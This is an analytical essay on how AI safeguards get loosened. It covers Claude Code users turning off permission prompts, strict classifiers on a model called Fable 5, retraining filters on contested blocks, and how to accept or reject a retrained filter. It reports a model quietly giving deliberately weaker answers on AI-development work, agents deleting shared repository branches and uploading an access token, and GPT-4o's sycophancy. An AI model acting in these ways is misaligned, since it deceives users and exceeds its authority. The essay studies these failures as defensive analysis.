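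Claude Code users can loosen its permission prompts by clicking "don't ask again", writing a standing rule that allows every command of a certain kind, or starting a session in a mode that bypasses the checks. They can also keep the prompts and stop reading them, which does not show in the settings.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent with full automatic approval, approving nothing by hand, in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. The rise was gradual, which Anthropic thinks suggests that users' trust in the agent grew steadily.

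The study also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic argues that people keep supervising the agent as they gain experience, but do it differently. Beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

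This is a reasonable account of ordinary programming mistakes, because a programmer can usually stop the agent, read what it wrote and undo it. It works less well for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database. An approval prompt holds the command until someone decides. Without one, the user has to interrupt in time, and the command may finish before anyone can react.

The reasons users give for interrupting also suggest that most interruptions have little to do with danger. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The next, at 17 percent, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Stopping a harmful action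 wasn't among the five most common reasons. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the doubling of interruptions doesn't show that safety checks doubled. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also notes that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without interrupting.

The average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This supports the idea that people supervise less because the agent has become more reliable. But the success rate measures whether the agent finished the task, and an agent can do something nobody wanted and still finish.

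Anthropic found a related pattern among companies that build their own agents on its models. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so agents may get the least supervision on the tasks where they have the most chances to make mistakes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of all actions were irreversible, which makes light supervision less worrying on average, but a company whose agent takes one of those actions by mistake can't undo it.

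### Standing permissions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97 percent of permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written at least one standing rule that allows shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

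Some of these rules are much broader than they look. A rule that allows any Python program permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet. Anthropic counts such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing every command. It reports that 5 percent of users allow any shell command outright and another 43 percent have rules like the Python one, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Depending on which it means, between a quarter and nearly half of active users have given the agent almost blanket permission.

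A user who writes such a rule probably wants to stop being asked about one harmless script. But the rule stays in effect after the user is done with the script, and later covers programs the user has never thought about.

However, several of these figures can hardly fall. Someone who clicked "don't ask again" once in January and regretted it still counts toward the 62 percent. The growth in standing rules partly reflects the same thing, because longer-term users have had more chances to write one. The quarter of sessions that start in bypass mode is more informative, because that share would fall if users went back to the prompts. Anthropic reports only one value for it, so we don't know whether it was rising.

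Users who accept 97 percent of commands may still be paying attention, since a careful person would accept 97 percent if that many were fine. Anthropic cites as evidence of inattention that users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent asks them to approve. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, among other reasons, and a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command.

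Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave an acceptance rate of 93 percent, so rejections seem to have fallen from 7 percent of prompts to 3 percent. Careful users would probably reject a larger share over time, because as they exempt routine commands, the remaining prompts should concern less routine ones. The agent may have started to propose better commands, users may have been reading less carefully, or Anthropic may have calculated the two figures differently.

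### Testers who approved a dangerous command

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study in a test environment and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect because only the text had changed.

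Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less reason to be careful than working programmers do, since the project wasn't theirs and a disaster wouldn't have harmed them. But people often take more care when they know someone is watching. It is hard to tell which effect was stronger, so the 13.6 percent figure may not be a good estimate for real users. Even if real users rejected three times as many dangerous commands, though, they would still approve most of them.

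The fall from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with people becoming less attentive as they answer more prompts, but it could also reflect differences between testers, because each saw only one planted command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose at random when to show the command, or how many testers were in the early and late groups. If the vendor chose a random point in time, quick clickers would be overrepresented among testers who had answered many prompts, and fatigue would explain less of the fall.

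Even so, the study suggests that how much protection users lose by turning the prompts off depends on how carefully they were reading them. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command. Someone who catches 13.6 percent of these commands answers about 7,400 prompts for each one caught, and someone who catches 5 percent answers 20,000. A careful reader who catches 90 percent answers about 1,100. Switching to automatic approval removes a working safeguard for the careful reader, but very little protection for a tired user, who had already lost most of it without changing any settings.

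An auditor who looks only at settings would mistake the user who left every prompt on for the safe one and the user who turned them off for the reckless one. The prompts may even do harm if a manager takes them as proof that a person has reviewed each command.

### Drift, trust or different users

The rise in automatic approval from 20 to over 40 percent of sessions looks like people gradually becoming less cautious, but it could also come from differences between users. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the beginning.

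The average rate of automatic approval could double as users drop out, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose one user in five approves automatically in 40 percent of sessions from the first day, and everyone else does so in 15 percent. The average among beginners is 20 percent. If only the first group reaches 750 sessions, the average at that point is 40 percent. The same problem arose with cars, where high mileage turned out to be more a sign of driving a lot than of having lost patience.

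The mix of users was also changing quickly. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and new users start with no standing rules. If they behaved like earlier beginners, they would have held down the share of users with rules and hidden some of the loosening among established users, but if they came from forums where people recommend bypassing the checks, they would have raised it.

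Differences between users are unlikely to explain the whole rise in automatic approval, because the agent asked about each action by default, so nearly everyone who approved automatically must have changed a setting at some point. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may just be people adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. As with the lane warnings, each user may also have made a single abrupt change, even though the average rises smoothly.

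Justified trust probably also explains a good part of it. Programmers can test the agent's work and keep earlier versions of their files, so they quickly find out whether the agent is reliable and can repair most damage. Anthropic notes that people may come to trust agents more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Some users may also have run the agent in an isolated environment, where a bad command can't do much damage. For them, turning off the prompts would correct an overly cautious default. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the bypassed sessions were isolated, but it describes bypassing as unsafe in most situations.

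There are also signs that users trusted agents more than they should have. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. An agent can work well for weeks before doing something like this, so people who judge it by a few recent sessions will tend to trust it too much. Many of the people who loosened the prompts would have lost their own work if a command had gone wrong, but that risk didn't keep them strict.

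The growth in standing rules comes closest to showing that users weaken their protections over time. Users add these rules one at a time to deal with particular situations, the rules persist, and the share of users who have them was rising by about a percentage point a week. The tester study suggests a further loss of protection that doesn't show up in the settings. The curve by number of sessions is weaker evidence, because the users with many sessions may largely be different people from those with few. None of this evidence establishes that users are worse off on balance, since the prompts caught very little and often interrupted users. To find out, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time and compare the damage before and after they changed their settings.

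Anthropic's interests are a reason to treat its findings with some caution. It published the August figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check by default, and evidence that people review commands badly supports that decision. It also stands to gain if customers leave its agents running for longer. In February, it presented automatic approval as a sign that experienced users supervise differently, and advised against rules requiring a person to approve every action. In August, it emphasised users who click through prompts by reflex. Both accounts could be true, of different users or at different moments, but both lead to the conclusion that the prompts are dispensable. An independent study could test that conclusion, and might well confirm it.

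The August change also makes later figures harder to compare with earlier ones. From 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans start with the automated check unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. A fall in the number of people who bypass the checks would partly reflect Anthropic's decision, just as the number of unfiltered Gemini applications partly reflects a decision by Google.

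### When only the provider can adjust the filter

Users of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026, could not adjust the threshold of its safety classifiers. These classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks and dangerous biology. When one flags a request, a less capable model answers instead and the user sees a notice.

Anthropic made these filters strict on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

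The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable "What is protein?" and the classifier passed the question to the weaker model. A day later, the same question got a normal answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports the test and describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, also thought they were a little too "trigger-happy".

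The angriest complaints concerned a restriction that users couldn't see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5 detected work on building advanced AI systems, it gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, called the restriction appalling. Others accused the company of sabotaging competitors while continuing to use the model for its own AI research.

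By the day after the launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Requests of this kind would now go openly to the weaker model, as biology requests already did. The company changed what users could see but didn't agree to help with more of these requests, so this was not a loosening in the sense used here.

Making a filter visible to users still helps the provider set the right threshold. A researcher who gets a poor answer from a model with a hidden filter can't tell whether the filter reacted by mistake or the model isn't good at the task. The researcher therefore can't report a false alarm, and the provider doesn't get the information it needs to correct a setting that is too strict. Hiding a filter would reduce the pressure to loosen it, whether its blocks were justified or mistaken.

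The next change made a filter stricter. On 12 June, the US government restricted exports of the model after learning of a reported weakness in its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the behaviour in the report but flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic said it would work to reduce these false alarms.

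Biology users did not get a less restrictive filter until 7 August. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier blocks, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, about 85 percent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. People asking about lab results or symptoms should now rarely trigger the filter.

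The change was very probably a correction, because the original filter had blocked a question about protein. Retraining may also have made the classifier better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, which a user couldn't have done by moving a slider. But Anthropic reported only that the new version still generally reacts to harmful and risky research requests. It didn't report what share of these requests each version catches, so outsiders can't work out how many false alarms the change avoided for each additional harmful request it missed.

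In two months, Anthropic made one filter stricter, another looser and a third visible, while Claude Code's users mostly changed their settings in one direction. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic heard from customers about false alarms and from outside researchers and the government about a miss. A company that runs a chatbot rarely has anyone looking for what its filters miss.

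Providers also feel pressure to loosen their filters, because wrongly blocked users are paying customers who can complain on launch day. The Fable 5 record shows that a provider can keep a filter strict despite complaints when it thinks the harm could be catastrophic. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Researchers in those fields could ask Anthropic for vetted access to looser filters but couldn't change the threshold themselves. The record covers only one model from one company over two months, during which a government intervened, so it can't show that providers resist this pressure for long.

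## Retraining a filter on labels and feedback from users

Retraining can make a filter more accurate, as it may have done for Anthropic's biology classifier. But it needs labelled examples, and the easiest ones to collect come from users who contest a block. Because users seldom learn what the filter let through, a provider that trains on their complaints can loosen the filter without meaning to.

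### Labels that come only from blocked requests

Suppose the hypothetical chat filter, at the setting that is best for everyone, screens a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It blocks 743 of the harmful requests and about 89,100 harmless ones. Users contest a tenth of the blocks in each group, labeling those requests "safe", so the provider receives about 8,910 correct labels and 74 wrong ones. The provider receives no labels for the 257 harmful requests that got through, because the people who sent them have no block to contest.

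Suppose also that the provider first trained the filter on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples. In effect, the filter estimates how many harmful examples there are for each harmless one at a given score, and blocks the request if the estimate is above 2. The provider now adds the contested blocks to the training set and retrains. If L is the true likelihood ratio at a score above the old threshold, the new estimate is

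estimate = 10,000L / (10,000 + 99,900 + 100L)

The denominator of the estimate contains the original harmless examples, a tenth of the 999,000 harmless requests, and a tenth of the harmful requests, which are now mislabeled as harmless. The estimate reaches 2 only when the true ratio, L, is about 22. The retrained filter therefore lets through every request with L between 2 and 22, and its detection rate falls from 74 to 29 percent. A user who bore only a tenth of the harm from misses would have chosen almost the same setting, although the users here may want full protection and have reported honestly.

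Removing the 74 wrong labels would barely help, since the detection rate would still be about 29 percent. Nearly all the damage comes from correct labels, because they all come from above the threshold and are all "safe". A provider that checked the labels would find more than 99 percent of them correct.

If the provider adds the contested blocks from another million requests and retrains again, the filter becomes looser still.

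| Times retrained | Harmful requests caught, of 1,000 | Harmless requests blocked | Blocks contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 743 | 89,100 | 8,984 |
| 1 | 289 | 5,300 | 559 |
| 2 | 187 | 1,900 | 212 |
| 3 | 137 | 990 | 113 |

Complaints fall by almost 99 percent, so the retraining looks like a success when judged by complaints. But if a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, everyone's expected loss per 1,000 requests rises from about 217 to 361 after the first round of retraining alone.

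The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. With 100,000 original examples of each kind, the first round would lower the detection rate only to 62 percent. A real filter also uses more information than a single score. Correct labels might teach it to recognise murder scenes in novels, for example, so that it could block fewer of them without missing more real threats. The calculation leaves out this benefit, which is the main reason to retrain.

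To correct the bias, the provider has to choose which requests to label, and include some that the filter passed. Suppose reviewers read a random tenth of the blocked requests. That is as many as users contested, but the reviewers label 74 of them harmful. They also read 35,000 of the roughly 910,000 passed requests and find about ten harmful requests. The provider then weights each label by the number of requests it represents, 10 for a blocked request and 26 for a passed one. The weighted labels contain harmful and harmless requests in their true proportions at every score. Once the provider allows for the base rate, the boundary returns to a ratio of about 2.

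Without weights, ten harmful labels would make almost no difference if the provider added them to 8,984 safe ones. Contested blocks can't be weighted properly because nobody knows how likely each user was to complain, but reviewers can still use them to decide where to look.

Reviewers can also save time by concentrating on requests that the filter almost blocked. About half of the harmful requests that the filter misses score within half a standard deviation below the threshold. One in 830 passed requests in that range is harmful, compared with one in 3,500 overall, so reviewers need to read about 8,300 requests there to find ten misses. The provider still needs a smaller random sample of the other passed requests, because the filter may give a very low score to a kind of harm that was missing from its training data.

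### What further training does to detection elsewhere

Many chat filters are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is harmful. Further training changes a guard model's weights, so it can alter the model's judgements on subjects that the new data doesn't cover.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) further trained three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from a general collection of instructions and answers, then tested each model on 20 harmful prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85 percent of the prompts before the training and none afterwards. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35 to 5 percent, while that of Meta's LlamaGuard-3 rose from 5 to 15 percent.

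These figures are weak evidence about user feedback. The researchers counted refusals by searching for keywords, and each prompt was worth 5 percentage points. LlamaGuard-3 scored 5 percent before any extra training, which suggests that the keyword search misclassified its answers, since guard models usually give a verdict such as "unsafe" rather than a worded refusal. The training examples also taught the models to follow instructions, whereas a deployer would normally train on labelled verdicts. Granite Guardian gave incoherent answers to every prompt, a failure that even a brief test would have exposed.

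A second test by Hossain and colleagues is more worrying because the damage was easier to overlook. They ran WildGuard on four collections of harmful requests, with LlamaGuard-3 as the judge. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2 to 17.1 percent. It rose from 10 to 40 percent for malware and hacking but stayed at 6 percent for cybercrime. The figures for single categories seem to be based on only 10 to 16 prompts each, but they suggest that a filter can lose much of its protection in one area while it keeps working in most others.

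An experiment at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, comes closer to training on complaints. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, began with a filter that caught 97.4 percent of harmful requests disguised as role play but also blocked 66.9 percent of harmless role play. They retrained it only on new examples that the old version had classified wrongly or with low confidence, most of which were harmless. False alarms fell to 3.1 percent, but the detection rate also fell, to 89.4 percent. When they included some examples that the old version had handled well, false alarms fell to 1.7 percent and the detection rate was 97.7 percent.

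User complaints likewise contain only alleged errors and none of the cases the filter got right. Sangfor's examples at least included correctly labeled harmful ones, so retraining on complaints alone would probably damage the filter more.

Training on narrow data can also make a filter too strict. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) further trained LlamaGuard-3 on 480 labelled items from a simulated surge of disinformation. Across five runs, its detection rate rose by an average of 6.3 points, but in four of them it blocked more harmless items than their limit allowed.

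The usual protection is to mix examples of what the model should still refuse into the new data. Chat models also lose safety behaviour when developers train them on harmless examples. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) reduced the resulting harmfulness by up to 41 percent with well-chosen safety examples that added only 0.05 percent to the training data. Developers can also confine the change to one part of the filter. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a filter with specialized parts for different kinds of harm, and reports that updating it locally preserved detection within categories better than repeatedly retraining a single model. The single model remained highly competitive at classifying content as simply safe or unsafe.

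### Rewriting the policy that the model reads

A deployer that uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, or a similar model, can respond to complaints by editing the written policy instead of retraining the model. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, describes such a model, called CoPE, which his company trained to follow whatever policy it receives with little influence from prior assumptions about harm. In about an hour, he used it to make a filter for requests to undress real people in photographs. He hadn't tried the filter on a second set of examples and expected it to be somewhat less accurate there, but argued that an operator could fix any gaps by revising the policy. Willner co-founded the company that offers CoPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

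Editing a filter's written rules avoids the accidental damage that retraining can do to its weights, but the editor still sees complaints only about blocked requests. Someone who reads thousands of justified complaints, and never sees the harmful requests that the filter missed, will tend to write exceptions. An exception applies immediately to every request it covers, so one careless sentence can loosen a filter faster than a batch of labels can. But a colleague can read that sentence and ask what else it would let through.

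In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a test at Uber of a filter that keeps an AI agent to its job, such as booking travel, by comparing each message with a written list of allowed requests. They studied both the filter's misses and its false alarms, then made the wording of the list more precise. The share of off-topic requests that the filter caught rose from 83.3 to 93.5 percent, and the share of attacks it caught rose slightly to 97 percent. It still wrongly blocked just under 4 percent of legitimate messages. The errors they studied came from the same benchmark as these results, so the results may overstate the improvement, though the researchers also report a check on separate data.

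A further edit, which added a list of forbidden requests, reduced misses from 4.7 to 2.0 percent of the messages the filter should have blocked, but raised false alarms from 3.6 to 8.2 percent of legitimate messages.

### Adding a corrective layer

A third approach leaves the filter and its policy unchanged and adds a layer that can reverse the filter's verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu, at the University of Texas at Austin, built such a layer from a small statistical model that uses a classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to conflict with the deployer's policy. The layer reverses any verdict it estimates is more likely wrong than right. One part of the layer handles "safe" verdicts, where the only possible error is a miss, and another handles "unsafe" verdicts, where the only possible error is a false alarm. This division worked better than a single estimator in all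 60 comparisons.

In their own tests on three classifiers and two datasets, the layer caught between 29 and 81 percent of the harmful items that the classifiers had missed. Those percentages don't count harmful items that a classifier had caught but the layer released. However, overall agreement with the policy, which accounts for every kind of error, rose in all six combinations of classifier and dataset. The share of harmless items blocked fell in three combinations and rose in three, by up to 7 points. An AI model, GPT-5-Nano, judged what the policy required, so the layer learned that model's interpretation of it.

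The default rule for reversing a verdict would be dangerous where harm is rare. Only about one in 120 of the chat filter's blocks is correct, even at the best setting for everyone. If the layer had only the filter's score, it would reverse every block that was more likely wrong than right, and the filter would then catch about 7 of every 1,000 harmful requests. A deployer would have to make the layer account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Training the layer on contested blocks would increase the danger, because they would teach it to reverse blocks and give it no examples of misses to correct.

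LiSA, from Google and Seoul National University, is meant for deployments where reports from users are few and unreliable. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, keep the original guardrail fixed and give it a memory of written rules, which another AI model derives from reported mistakes. A broad rule has no effect until enough reports support it. With s supporting reports and none against, the system's confidence in the rule is

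confidence = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

and the rule needs a confidence of 0.55. Four reports give 0.549 and five give 0.607, so the fifth report activates it. If one report contradicts the rule, it needs about seven in support. The system also writes narrow rules for places where similar cases received different labels, and these take effect without the confidence test.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on simulated streams of 50 or 60 requests a day for five to ten days. They measured F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct, and averaged it over the "allow" and "refuse" decisions. The average was 0.818 without adaptation and 0.962 with LiSA. When they flipped 20 percent of the reported labels at random, LiSA scored 0.917, while a version without the confidence test scored 0.854.

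LiSA is therefore fairly robust to random mistakes in the reports, but the tests did not include one-sided reporting. At the end of each simulated day, the system received reports of every mistake it had made, including misses. In real use, complaints would support rules that allow things and rarely contradict them, and with thousands of contested blocks, five reports would accumulate quickly. The deployer can require more confidence for rules that allow than for rules that refuse. Requiring 0.9, for example, would take 28 uncontradicted reports. That would slow the loosening, but reports contradicting the rules that allow would still be rare.

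### Letting people decide what a report means

Sangfor and Uber both use adaptive filters in their products, and both require people to check what has gone wrong before the filter changes.

Sangfor's system learns mainly from misses, which are harmful requests that the filter let through. Security staff look for new attacks, and customers report misses, as when a bank complained about requests for help with gambling. So customers do report misses if they have a strong reason to look for them. Once staff confirm a failure, AI models write about 4,000 training examples, including harmless requests on the same subject so that the filter doesn't learn to block the subject altogether. In each round, Sangfor retrains the filter from the original base model on the examples kept from every round so far.

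Ming and colleagues report that a round of retraining takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the company's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The detection rate for gambling rose from 42.6 to 98.9 percent and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 1.5 percent, so this retraining improved the filter. Scores on six general benchmarks mostly held, although one fell from 77.8 to 73.8 after the gambling round and then recovered most of the loss.

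At Uber, reports about errors, new attacks and changes in traffic can start an investigation but never change the policy by themselves. Reviewers first establish whether the filter was wrong. A program then groups the confirmed errors and drafts a change, but it can't alter the labels or approve its own draft. After tests and independent human review, the new policy runs in "shadow mode", where it produces verdicts on live traffic without affecting users. It then applies to a limited share of traffic before it replaces the old policy.

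Pal and colleagues report that the filter wrongly blocks under 1 percent of legitimate messages in production and wrongly allows under 2 percent of those it should stop. The company chose an underlying model that let through 15 percent of attacks in a test, compared with 7 percent for a slower alternative, because it blocked fewer legitimate requests and met the company's time limit.

| System | What changes | Where the labels in the tests came from | Who ran the tests |
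|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | Written rules beside a fixed guardrail | All mistakes in a simulated stream, with some labels flipped at random | Its developers |
| Regime-Conditional Verification | A layer over a fixed classifier | An AI judge's verdicts on harmful and harmless items | Its developers |
| Sangfor's filter | The model's weights | Failures that staff confirmed, and generated examples of both kinds | Its developers |
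| Persona Guardrail | Lists of allowed and forbidden requests | A benchmark with labels for both kinds | Its developers |

None of these tests used labels supplied over repeated rounds by people who gain from fewer blocks, so a deployer can't use the good results to predict what would happen with such labels.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In one documented case, users' ratings helped to weaken a safeguard that was part of a chat model's own behaviour, not a separate filter. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout was complete. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised this behaviour as a safety problem, particularly for users' mental health.

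OpenAI explained the following week that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Users could rate answers as good or bad, so the ratings were not one-sided in the way contested blocks are. But people rate an answer just after reading it, before any harm from bad encouragement appears.

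The update also did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the update. It later said this was the wrong decision. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. But the case shows that a developer can collect a lot of favourable evidence about an update without testing for the harm it causes.

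### Accepting or rejecting a retrained filter

A provider or deployer can guard against these failures with an acceptance procedure that it writes before it sees the retrained filter. The first requirement is to use separate data for proposing a change and for judging it. Uber splits its examples before revising the policy, and keeps near-duplicates and messages from the same attack campaign in the same part of the split, so that a new version can't pass because it was developed on almost identical cases.

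Developers may use the blocks that users contest to help propose a change to the filter, but should never use them to decide whether to adopt it. In the worked example, the retrained filter would allow about 94 percent of the harmless requests that the old one blocked, so it would appear very successful if tested on new complaints.

Measuring how retraining changed a filter requires a fixed set of harmful cases from every category the filter is meant to stop, including those the retraining didn't target. The set has to be large. If the true detection rate is 74 percent, a test with 100 harmful cases has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, and one with 2,000 has a standard error of about 1 point. When Sandoval and Topcu repaired their layer after simulated changes in traffic, 79 of 100 repairs passed a test that allowed detection to fall by up to 5 points, but detection improved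 in only 44 of those 79. The test used only 300 labels, and its standard error for detection was between 3 and 7 points, so some repairs may have passed by chance. New kinds of harm should go into a separate set so that results on the original set stay comparable.

The third element is a maximum permitted fall in detection, both overall and in each category. Sangfor releases a new version only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on F1 for the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. The 5-point limit is measured from the previous version, so six rounds could remove 30 points without breaking it, although nothing like that happened in Sangfor's published rounds. Measuring from the original approved version would prevent this.

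F1 can also stay the same when detection falls. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, a filter that catches 98 percent of the harmful items and wrongly blocks 10 percent of the harmless ones has an F1 of 94. A filter that catches 90 percent and wrongly blocks 1 percent has the same F1 but misses five times as many harmful items. The limit should therefore apply to the detection rate itself.

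How far detection should be allowed to fall depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For the chat filter, losing one percentage point of detection means ten more misses per million requests. If a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, the new version must raise at least 5,000 fewer false alarms per million requests to justify that loss. A limit on the total fall in detection is still useful, because the estimate of 500 may be wrong and the people harmed by misses may not have agreed to it.

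Shadow mode lets reviewers check the change on live traffic before it takes effect. They need to read only a sample of the requests that the old version blocks and the new one would pass. In the worked example, these make up about 84,000 of every million requests, and one in 186 is harmful, so reviewers would find ten of the additional misses after reading about 1,900 requests. They would also learn that the change avoids about 185 false alarms for each extra miss, far short of the 500 needed, and could reject it before it let anything through.

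Finally, the deployer should be able to undo an update. This requires keeping the old weights, threshold and policy text together, since restoring only one of them may produce a filter that nobody has tested. Uber leaves its previous policy in place until the new one has passed every stage, and can restore it afterwards. Sangfor always retrains from the base model, so it can discard a bad round without leaving traces in the weights. But if the labels behind a rejected version stay in the training data, the next round will use them again.

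## Deciding who may change what in specialised and general-purpose systems

An acceptance test protects people only if someone has the authority to reject a filter that fails it. The authority a provider can safely leave to users depends partly on the kind of system. A specialised system, such as a sepsis detector or a lane warning, does one job, while a general-purpose model does many.

### How the two kinds of deployment differ

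| What determines how much control is safe | Specialised system | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| How many purposes one setting serves | Usually one | Every purpose of every deployer that keeps the default |
| Whether anyone can know the base rate and the costs of errors | The deployer can often estimate them from its records | The provider sees a mixture of uses, and each deployer knows only its own |
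| Whether misses come back to the person who set the threshold | Sometimes, as when a patient's infection gets worse on the ward | Seldom, because the harm usually happens after the conversation |
| Who is harmed | Patients, drivers or people in a database | End users, and strangers whom nobody can identify |
| Whether the user is a supervised professional | Often | Sometimes, but many are developers working alone |
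| Whether anyone validated the configured version | Often at the recommended threshold, rarely at others | Rarely, because there are so many combinations |

The last row matters because a published detection rate applies only to the threshold and population that the researchers tested. A hospital that moves the threshold of its sepsis detector can no longer rely on the published rate. The user of a general-purpose model may have no relevant figure to start from. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists four main categories of harm for Gemini, and a developer can choose among four levels of blocking in each. A developer who picks one of the 256 possible combinations will probably be the first to try it on their particular group of users.

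### Local knowledge and shared defaults

The case for local control is strongest in specialised systems. A neonatal nurse, unlike the alarm's maker, knows which babies are on extra oxygen. But people in the same profession can share an interest in the wrong setting. When British police forces wanted more leads from face matching, the national council that set the threshold also represented the police, and it gave in to them. Supervision by colleagues helps only if someone in the chain of supervision is harmed by, or accountable for, the errors that users hardly notice.

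Providers of general-purpose systems, by contrast, can't know what each customer is doing, so a strict default will block some legitimate uses. But a loose default, like Google's for Gemini, applies to every deployer that never opens the settings.

Suppose that the provider of the hypothetical chat filter serves two kinds of deployment in equal numbers. In one, 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and in the other, 1 in 10,000. A miss is as bad as 500 false alarms in both.

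| Who sets the threshold | Everyone's average cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Each deployer, weighing everyone's losses | 129 |
| The provider, with one setting for all | 149 |
| Each deployer, bearing a tenth of the harm from misses | 200 |

Local control works better the more deployers care about losses to others as well as their own. In this example, it beats the provider's single setting only when deployers bear more than about 35 percent of the harm from misses. That figure would be lower if the deployments differed more, because a single setting would fit them less well. The figure also depends on the provider weighing everyone's losses, which it may not do if its paying customers complain about blocked requests.

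A provider could get most of the benefit of local knowledge without trusting every deployer by holding them all to the setting that suits the riskier group, then loosening the filter for those that show that harm is rare in their own use. If the provider sorted deployers perfectly, the average cost would fall to 129. It should therefore ask them for evidence about base rates and consequences, not about how annoying the filter is.

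### A general model inside a hospital tool

Some deployments count as both specialised and general-purpose. Omar Elhanafy, a developer, asked on Microsoft's support forum how to build an agent that detects signs of self-harm and acts on them. The platform's own self-harm filter interfered. Even after he set it to block as little as he could, the agent ignored instructions or failed to finish.

A hospital that built a triage tool on such a model would have the same difficulty, with higher stakes. A general filter blocks messages about suicide, but in a triage tool those are the messages a nurse most needs to see, so blocking them is dangerous. The provider can't loosen the filter for everyone, because the looser setting might be reckless in a companion chatbot for teenagers.

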